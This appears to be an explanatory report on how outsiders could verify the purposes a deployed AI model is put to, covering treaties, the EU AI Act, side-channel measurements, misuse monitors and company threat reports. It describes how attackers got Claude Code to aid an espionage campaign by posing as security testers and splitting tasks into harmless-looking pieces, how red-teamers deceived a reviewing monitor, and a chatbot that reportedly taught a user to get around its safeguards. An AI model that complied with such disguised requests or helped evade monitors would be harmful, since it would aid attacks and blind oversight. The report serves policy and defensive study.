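# Verifying What a Deployed AI Model Is Used For

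## What does it mean to verify what a deployed model is used for?

A deployed AI model has finished training and now does work for people, such as answering questions, writing text and code, or taking actions through other software. Some laws, contracts and proposed treaties allow an organisation to run such a model but forbid certain purposes, such as fraud or covert political influence. Verifying use means checking, from outside the organisation, whether it follows these rules. Regulations based on computing power do not help much here. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that they all apply to the computation used to train a model, and that none attaches an obligation to running it.

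Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who holds a copy of them can run the model to answer requests, which is called inference. Many customers never hold the weights and instead have hosted access, which means they send requests to the provider's servers, where the model runs, and receive its answers. The provider can therefore read the requests and answers if its contracts allow it. When an agency or company runs its own copy on its own machines, no provider handles the requests, and an outsider who wants to know what the model does there has much less information to start with.

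### Monitoring and verification

Use monitoring means examining a model's requests, answers and actions for prohibited uses, whoever does the examining. Verification goes further by giving an outside party evidence, beyond the operator's word, that the operator keeps a rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a ban on using models for certain AI research, and notes that many AI companies already run classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text) over their own traffic. According to the paper, adding one more prohibited use would be a small difficulty, and the large one would be "proving comprehensive monitoring to external inspectors".

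Ansari makes the same distinction between monitoring, which gives a regulator an account of what happened, and verification, which shows that the account is true. Counting the tokens (word fragments) in each request is monitoring, and all four providers in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offer it. A certificate from a protected part of the chip, showing that a particular model produced a particular answer, would be verification, but none of the four offers one through the interface its customers use. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen have commercial components in production, but none is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The readiness ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

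Ansari's verification category also includes a provider's own report that it ran a test, which is looser than the word suggests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, takes the stricter view that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. The stricter meaning is the one that matters for prohibited uses, because an operator hiding such a use also writes its own reports.

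How much assurance is enough? Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Confidence comes in degrees. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, sets the bar at a system under which evasion is either very likely to come to light or too small to be consequential. The paper assumes a covert adversary, one who cheats only while hidden. Such an adversary has reason to stop when

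*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the gain from cheating. If exposure would cost a government twenty times what the violation earns it, any detection probability above 5 per cent is enough. But *C* shrinks if the government can pass off an anomaly as a technical fault, which Cankaya treats as a serious problem for deterrence.

Detecting violations is separate from punishing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, makes this distinction and points to nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations and refers apparent ones to states.

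### Who checks whom

In the literature, the prover is the party that operates the hardware and must show that it follows the rule, and the verifier is the outside party that wants the evidence. Both terms come from computer security. For Baker and colleagues, the prover can be a private institution or a government that constrains the companies on its territory, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party. Four pairs of prover and verifier cover most cases.

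Verification is hardest when the prover and verifier are rival states. Scher and Thiergart focus on how the United States and China could each verify that the other is keeping a bilateral agreement. In Cankaya's worst case, the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules, and the verifier is another government colluding with its own companies to use inspections to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Each side then needs protection from the other, and a method that simply gives the verifier access to the records would leave the prover unprotected.

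A regulator can compel a company in ways that a state cannot compel a rival state. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to its AI Act, the AI Office, which supervises part of the Act for the European Commission, can order inspections of operators under its authority and impose periodic penalty payments on those that refuse. But regulators may not use such powers. A year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that the authority to enforce them was scattered across many national bodies and that no enforcement action had been announced.

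Auditors, the third kind of verifier, usually depend on what the company lets them see. The UN brief lists four routes to verification: human-led audits, software audit trails, hardware mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers. It notes that audits require some access and trust.

The last pair is a developer and its customer. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it and the user who sends it requests, and these are often different organisations. If a customer runs the weights on its own machines under a licence that forbids surveillance, the developer is the verifier and the customer is the prover. With hosted access, the customer may instead have reason to doubt the provider. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) considers clients of a cloud service who have no guarantee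 that the model they asked for produced the answer they got.

### What the rules forbid

An approved model, called "whitelisted" in much of the literature, is one the rules allow an operator to run. A prohibited use, often called "blacklisted", is a purpose the rules forbid even for an approved model.

Cankaya gives a short list of prohibited uses that an agreement between the United States, China and others might contain: covert influence or deception campaigns run with AI, fraud and ransom, and help for unapproved users in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) work. The list is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. The last prohibition depends on who is asking. The same answer about a pathogen may be lawful for an approved laboratory and prohibited for anyone else, and the text of the exchange does not necessarily show who received it.

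Article 5 of the EU AI Act is law. The compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* sums up the eight practices that the Act has prohibited since 2 February 2025, here slightly reworded:

- manipulation by subliminal techniques
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their conduct or character
- some forms of predictive policing
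- image databases built by untargeted scraping
- emotion recognition in the workplace
- biometric categorisation, the sorting of people by bodily data
- real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions

The 2026 amendments add two more, which apply from 2 December 2026: AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

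The prohibitions in Article 5 differ in how much they depend on purpose. An inspector could recognise a camera network that identifies passers-by in real time from what the system does, but would still need to check why it is used to apply the exceptions. For exploitation of the vulnerable, the Act's recital, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, so an authority need not always prove intent. The two new items depend most on purpose. Someone who only uses a system breaks the law only by using it "for the purpose of generating or manipulating" the material. Someone who puts the system on the market can break the law if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and adequate safeguards are missing. An inspector may therefore need to examine an image generator's design in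 a case against its seller, but intent in a case against its user. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment of the specific situation, which is a demanding standard for any automatic check.

### Five claims, and what each leaves open

Suppose countries A and B have signed an agreement that lets each run models from an approved list but bars both from using them for covert influence campaigns. Country A runs an approved model in its own data centres for its ministries and companies. Country B suspects that one of A's agencies is using the model to write posts in the names of thousands of invented citizens of B, which A denies.

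Testing A's public chatbot would tell B very little. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products do not reveal non-public deployments, such as "large AI disinformation farms". A dishonest operator might also recognise the test and behave well during it. So B has to examine the systems behind the product, and it might want to check five claims about them.

The first thing to verify is where A's AI chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leaves. In their high-tech method, the time a chip takes to respond to servers in known places shows roughly where it is. With either method, B learns where the chips are but not what they do. Baker and colleagues describe going from locating a data centre to determining its use as a large leap.

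B could then ask whether the chips train models or only run them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that with 2025 algorithms, training needs much higher bandwidth between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference by letting a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves while keeping their outside link fast enough for text but too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. A would pass this check even if B's suspicion were correct, because writing posts for invented citizens requires only inference.

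The third claim concerns which model runs. An approval means little if A submits one model for testing and runs another, so B would want evidence that the weights are the same. Cryptographers have worked on this, mostly with commercial clients in mind. Full cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation, in which the provider fixes a record of the model's internal computation in advance and then reveals a few randomly chosen entries. Even a perfect check of this kind would not detect the campaign in the example, because the campaign runs on the approved model.

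Baker and colleagues include among their sample rules a duty to reduce risk in large-scale deployment. A treaty could spell out this duty as a set of safeguards, with filters on certain inputs and oversight checks on outputs. B might verify that the filters process every request and still not know whether they catch the campaign, since a filter that works exactly as specified can let through a request for a friendly comment about a local election.

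To verify the use itself, B needs the content of A's requests and answers, or some trustworthy judgement of that content, and probably knowledge of where the answers went. B also needs to know that nothing is missing. Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because all of it must be known. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how the operator of a computing cluster could show an auditor that no undeclared workloads ran on it. A complete record would still need interpreting. The methods that Baker and colleagues survey apply to rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code, where data includes the requests and answers. A limit on training computation already has that form, but someone would first have to translate a rule such as "no covert influence campaigns" into it. Such a translation can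 lose much of the rule's meaning. In Baker and colleagues' table of sample rules, a restriction on models specialised for military purposes becomes limits on data, such as the use of weapons data.

Cankaya regards an approved model running covertly for a prohibited use as the hardest violation to defend against, and argues that a system able to detect it could also detect unapproved models and covert training. The argument assumes that the verifier can get recorded computations rerun to explain the traffic it observed. A system that detects unapproved models and covert training cannot necessarily detect a prohibited use of an approved model, as the example shows, and most proposals start with the earlier claims. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and say that their methods do not necessarily cover small deployments of frontier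 models. A campaign of written posts might well require less computation than that.

The UN brief lists several things that could be verified: compute capacities (how many chips are in use, their energy consumption and their power), protocols (whether systems follow declared procedures), data usage, location, and "application-specific verification". The brief describes the last as verifying whether an AI system was in use in a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military. That could help with a rule that keeps a model out of the armed forces altogether. It would do little to answer country B's question, because a ministry in country A can use the same model to draft public-health notices and to create fake citizens, and both uses fall under public administration.

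## Can a prohibited purpose be recognised from the outside?

If a ministry in country A uses one approved model for both public-health notices and fake citizen personas, country B needs evidence that distinguishes the two uses. It could look at the electricity the chips draw, account records, the text of requests and answers, the actions a model takes through other software, or effects outside the data centre. Each kind of evidence in this list is roughly more informative about purpose than the one before it and requires the operator to disclose more, except that B can observe some effects without entering A's data centres.

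### Power draw and network traffic

A verifier can clamp a probe around a chip's power cable and measure the current without relying on anything the operator reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one NVIDIA H200 AI chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces from seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads, and trained a classifier to sort the traces into training, inference and non-AI computation. On models absent from its training data, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time. Training stands out mainly because it includes a step that updates the weights, which inference lacks. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise against a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier caught the training at least 99 per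 cent of the time for three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88 per cent of the time for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the update step raised the fourth figure to 98 per cent or more.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from the chip's sensors instead. Gargiulo and Kulp put the method's average accuracy at about 98 per cent, but the operator's software collects the readings and could forge them.

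Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested only whether a chip's supply current looked like the work its operator had declared. He fitted a detector solely to recordings of the chip in three states: idle, reading prompts and generating text. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test used one small model on one chip. A verifier would also have to supervise the original recordings closely, since an operator who contaminates them can make the detector ineffective without setting off an alarm. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a chip doing only inference can be distinguished from one that also trains.

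None of these measurements would tell country B whether its suspicion is right. Scher and Thiergart expect the measurements to depend very little on subject matter, so a chip running a model that answers questions about sports would look very similar to one running the same model on questions about cybersecurity. They present this as likely, not as something they have measured, and count it as an advantage. Inspectors could record a chip's activity while the model works on harmless data, then check it without seeing the code or data when the same model handles national-security material. The same property that protects privacy would also prevent inspectors from recognising the model's purpose. Kimpson's detector would be correct, by its own standard, to raise no alarm over country A's invented citizens.

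But finer physical signals can carry content. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, and placed a magnetic probe against the circuit board beside the processor. A classifier used the emissions to identify which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model was generating, with 97.2 per cent accuracy. For words outside that set, a second method placed the right token among its top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000, in 67 per cent of cases. The conditions made the task easier, since the processor ran at a fixed speed, replies were exactly two tokens long, and there were more than 100,000 traces for the main set of words. A data-centre chip that serves many users at once would presumably be a much harder target. A verifier who recovered words like this would in effect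 be reading the text, so the method would not give B a discreet way to learn A's purposes.

Encrypted network traffic also leaks something about subject matter. A model's answer is often sent to the user as a stream of small packets, and anyone monitoring the connection can see their sizes and timing without decrypting them. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to infer a prompt's topic from this pattern, using 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is ever legal and 11,716 unrelated questions. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that a prompt's category affects the timing of the encrypted answer even when the model stays the same. By monitoring a cable, B might therefore learn that someone in A asks a lot about money laundering, but not whether that person launders money, works in a bank's compliance department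 or is studying law.

### Accounts and volume

Account records show who holds an account, when requests arrive and how many there are. They matter most for rules that depend on who is asking, such as one that reserves help with pathogens for approved laboratories. But the name on an account is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a study of misuse detection, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can open as many accounts as the job requires. The problem is different in country A, because the accounts would belong to ministries whose names B already knows.

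An observer can learn more from request volume about how someone uses a model than about why. Several requests a second, kept up for hours, come from a program rather than a person typing, but customer-service departments run such programs too. A sudden jump in volume is a reason to look more closely at what the requests contain.

### Requests that serve two ends

Scher and Thiergart note that a ban on all requests about cybersecurity may be easier to enforce than a ban on requests used for offensive cyber operations, which needs a more sophisticated classifier. This probably understates the difficulty, because a better classifier helps only if the purpose can be inferred from the text, and often it can't. Suppose someone asks a model to rewrite a paragraph about a closed bridge in the voice of a retired teacher. A novelist, an advertising agency or the office in country A that runs the invented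 citizens could all send that request in the same words, and the only difference would be where the paragraph went afterwards. Banning a whole topic avoids this problem but forbids a great deal of harmless work. Under a ban on all cybersecurity requests, for example, a hospital could not ask for help securing its own network.

Users can also misstate their purpose, and a reader cannot check a claim about the user's employer from the conversation alone. Users can split a long task into pieces that each look like ordinary work, so someone who reads only one conversation won't see the aim.

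The campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) combined all of these. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can carry out programming tasks by itself, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. Their software broke the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

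Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, and doesn't describe the detector. Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic found the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, which is plausible but goes beyond Anthropic's own account. Other signs helped Anthropic work out what had happened. At its peak the group sent several requests a second, too fast for a person to direct each step. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which was consistent with a model sifting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. Anthropic took a further ten days to map the operation.

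Use monitoring worked against GTG-1002, but Anthropic stopped the group only after its first intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic could see the group's requests and their timing only because the group used hosted access.

### Actions and effects

An agent, meaning a model that acts through other software, leaves richer evidence than a chat does. For GTG-1002, Claude scanned networks, tried stolen passwords, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A log that shows a model creating a hidden account on a company's server has fewer possible explanations than a conversation about network security.

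The log may still fit more than one purpose. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools made for security testing, and a tester hired by a company may do much of the same work. Only the tester has the target's permission, and the log may not show whether permission was given. But the log does identify the target. Anthropic notified affected organisations as it mapped the campaign, and an investigator could contact a target in a similar way to find out whether it had ordered a test.

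An influence campaign offers less of this kind of evidence. An agent that publishes the posts itself will leave a log of the website and accounts it used, but if a clerk in country A copies the text and posts it by hand, the model's record won't show where it was posted.

Country B might then look for the effects of the prohibited use. Posts from invented citizens have to appear where real citizens can read them, so B can collect them without any access to A. Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitoring downstream effects could support rules about inference, and that intelligence services could look for signs that a country is using far more capable models than the ones it submitted for testing. They add that two key uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and AI development itself, may be difficult to detect from outside. Effects also appear only after at least some of the harm, and they don't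 identify their cause, since a post does not show which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. B's case would be much stronger if it could link the effects to A's model use, for example by finding the text of a known fake post among A's recorded outputs, but B would need access to those records.

### How accurate are misuse detectors?

Kimpson points out that anomalies are hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended, and that an agreement can avoid this problem by requiring the operator to declare every workload, so that anything undeclared counts as an anomaly. This can work for a short list of computing jobs, but nobody could list every permitted conversation in advance, so a misuse detector has to recognise the prohibited ones. Its performance is measured by its detection rate (the share of prohibited uses it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of permitted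 uses it flags).

Brown and colleagues tested how well monitors detect cyber misuse within single conversations and across accounts. Their baseline was a standard monitor, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) that scores one conversation at a time for suspiciousness. It caught essentially all attacks within a single conversation, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent per session. When the researchers spread an attack over separate accounts, it caught only about 20 per cent.

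Their alternative keeps a memory of earlier traffic. It converts each new conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from other users. If one conversation is suspicious enough by itself, or a group accumulates several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reviews the most suspicious conversations together and assesses whether they form one campaign. This review is rare, so about 99 per cent of requests are barely delayed.

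The researchers tested both monitors on simulated traffic, hiding attacks among permitted conversations. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests.

| Permitted conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Permitted conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
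| 100 | one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | one conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Looking across accounts clearly helps, and it also catches attacks about 30 per cent earlier. But the advantage narrows as permitted traffic grows, and a hundred permitted conversations for each attack is still very few compared with real use. Six testers with full knowledge of the system then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. The system caught 82 per cent of the sessions in which they tried to deceive the reviewing model. It also helped against ordinary attempts to get round safeguards, because the testers reused variants of the same trick across accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. *Benchmarking Misuse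 Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, also found that divided tasks could often get past a monitor that looked across many requests.

The table's figures from the 2026 experiment measure how well a monitor recognises a type of task, which is easier than recognising a purpose. The attack conversations came from security exercises in which people break into practice systems. The test policy prohibited all such tasks and allowed ordinary programming and defensive security work. The researchers say they needed a rule to score against, and they don't claim that a real service should refuse the exercises. But under this policy nobody could attempt the same exercise for a permitted reason, so the experiment didn't test whether a monitor can tell permitted and prohibited reasons for the same task apart, as a rule about purpose requires.

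### A million false alarms a day

Now take a much better detector and a realistic haystack. A service handles a billion conversations a day, of which 1,000 are prohibited. The detector catches 95 per cent of the prohibited conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the permitted ones, about a fifteenth of the lowest false positive rate in the table. Each day it produces

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true alarms

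999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is genuine. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms would occupy more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days, and nearly all the conversations they read would be from users who had broken no rule. A false positive rate of 1.47 per cent would produce almost 15 million false alarms.

This happens because violations are rare. Detecting every violation would add 50 true alarms but would not remove any false ones. Random sampling has the same problem, since a sample of a million conversations would contain one prohibited conversation on average.

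A second check on the flagged conversations removes most of the false alarms, if it is independent of the first. With the same error rates, it keeps 95 per cent of the 950 true alarms, or about 900, and 0.1 per cent of the million false ones, or about 1,000. Investigators then have some 1,900 cases a day, nearly half of them genuine, but roughly 50 more violations are missed.

Independence here means that a permitted conversation wrongly flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other permitted conversation to be flagged by the second. That seems unlikely, because a security tester's conversation that sets off the first alarm by resembling an attack will resemble one just as much the second time. If the second check repeats even one in ten of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 of them remain, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. In the detector that Brown and colleagues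 built, both stages use the same language model with the same safety instructions, so anything the second stage adds must come from the extra conversations it reads.

A different model, or an AI inspector from another country, would presumably share fewer of the first detector's mistakes. But a second reader would not help with the retired teacher and the closed bridge, where even two perfect readers would reach the same verdict because the text is the same whoever sends it. A second check would be more independent if it used other evidence, such as who holds the account, whether the target says it ordered a test, or where a text later appeared. Gathering that evidence usually takes an investigation, and nobody can carry out a million investigations a day.

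A government looking for proof that a treaty has been broken may be able to use a much less sensitive detector than a company that wants to block every dangerous answer. Scher and Thiergart argue that an effective violation would probably take many requests, and that discovering even one would have significant consequences, so a classifier might be useful even if it missed most of them. If a detector caught only 10 per cent of prohibited conversations, a campaign of 100 conversations would still set off at least one alarm with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997 per cent. This again assumes that detections are independent, which may not hold if an operator finds a wording that evades the detector and reuses it.

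The verifier could then set the detector to flag only the most blatant cases. If it caught 10 per cent of the prohibited conversations and wrongly flagged one permitted conversation in ten million, it would raise about 100 true and 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate. The lowest false positive rate that Brown and colleagues report is nearly 150,000 times higher than that rate. Scher and Thiergart also consider it critical to check flagged requests further, for instance with human inspectors, because the classifier will make mistakes. They expect political and security concerns to make it difficult to agree on a way of doing this without leaking sensitive information.

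## What do AI companies already monitor, and who can check them?

Companies that host models already use software to flag suspicious requests and people to check the flags, which is close to what Scher and Thiergart recommend. But the company runs the software and employs the people, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of the results.

### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles threats of violence, starting with automated checks. OpenAI runs classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) over what users write and how they behave. It also uses hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Hash matching doesn't require judging the user's purpose, because the file is illegal whatever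 the purpose. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of child abuse material, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching.

Conversations about violence are harder to sort, since people also write about it in fiction or because they are afraid of it. Trained staff therefore read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or refer the case for closer study. A more accurate detector reduces their work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a classifier for images of child abuse that flagged 48 per cent fewer images in early tests but found as many abusive ones, so each flag was about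 twice as likely to be right.

If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account and any others it can link to the same person, and tries to stop that person from opening more. Users can appeal. Some violations bring a lighter penalty at first. For example, under measures OpenAI announced in November 2026, someone who asks ChatGPT for sexual material involving children gets a warning and a 24-hour suspension, and repeated violations lead to a permanent ban.

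Most cases involve only the company and the user. In a small number, OpenAI investigates in more depth, assesses the overall risk against structured criteria, and notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Investigators can also find misuse that the software alone would miss. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and says its automated safeguards and threat-intelligence team together identified them. Companies describe selected cases in public threat reports, such as Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. Google's threat-intelligence group described selected cases involving its Gemini models in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025).

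### The Tumbler Ridge account

Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the company decided against it.

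O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had picked out the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, but not the credible and imminent planning that the company required for a referral. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI set a high threshold because unannounced police visits to a user's home can cause distress and referrals raise privacy concerns.

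Those reasons have some merit, since planned attacks are rare and a low threshold would produce mostly false alarms. But the case shows that detecting a use and judging it are separate steps, and either can fail without the other. A verifier who had tested OpenAI's detector in June 2025 and found it excellent would have learned nothing about the threshold for calling the police.

OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return failed to detect the attacker's second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

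In a letter sent 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the same account. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

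Outsiders can't check much of this. O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of it came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could perhaps have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Global News asked the company exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon had seen no detailed plan for carrying out the commitments. OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the Canadian government, so the minister had to assess the company's decision without the evidence behind it.

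More came out months later through a journalist and lawsuits. An American journalist revealed some of the conversations and found that the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia also sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

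Outsiders cannot easily establish even who makes these decisions. In November a British public inquiry into a different attack questioned Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy. If HeadTopics, a news aggregator, reports him accurately in *Southport Inquiry*, he said that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls. That may describe the process since the changes, or it may contradict the lawsuits. A court could settle this by ordering OpenAI to produce its internal messages, but only for one case and long after the harm.

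### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests, the total for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations the cases came from. Without an earlier total, the figure can't show whether referrals rose or fell, or whether the new criteria changed anything.

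OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. It has promised to share "meaningful findings", but the company decides which findings are meaningful.

One referral did become public in some detail. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. A judge who receives only the user's messages depends on the company for the replies, which could matter a lot if, for instance, the conversation was a story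 that the model had encouraged the user to continue.

### Threat reports as evidence

Threat reports describe what a model was used for in more detail than counts do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. The reports are good evidence that a provider that hosts a model can sometimes recognise a prohibited purpose, and the cases suggest why it succeeds.

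Users often reveal their purpose to the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. If an office in country A used a model to write its posts but not its progress reports, its provider would have far less evidence of the purpose.

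Other cases in Anthropic's report show that an account or a type of task may reveal little about a user's purpose. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records for that key would have pointed to a legitimate customer. One of these attackers also claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the same person had both a permitted and a prohibited purpose for the same targets.

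Outsiders can check the parts of a case that leave traces outside the AI company's records. Anthropic describes a group, apparently tied to Russian espionage, that redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to plant malicious software on their devices. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team published a report on that method in July 2026. The report supports Anthropic's account of the attack but not its account of what Claude did, since the evidence for that is in Anthropic's records.

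The reports can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, which are not typical. A company with a poor detector would also have fewer cases to publish, so it might seem to have less misuse than a company with a good one.

A company could estimate what it misses by comparing two ways of finding misuse. Suppose its software flags 600 fraud operations in a year, and investigators working from outside tips find 100, of which the software had already flagged 40. The software then catches roughly 40 per cent of operations, and the likely total is

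600 × 100 / 40 = 1,500

although the company has found only 660. The estimate assumes that the tips are a fair sample of all the operations. They probably aren't, since a well-hidden operation attracts fewer tips, so 1,500 is more likely to be too low than too high. Still, a company could publish the size of the overlap without revealing a single conversation, and an auditor could check it.

### What ban counts leave out

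Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. Anthropic (2025) gives figures for the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) for the second half, and the company's July 2026 update for the first half of 2026. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
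| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

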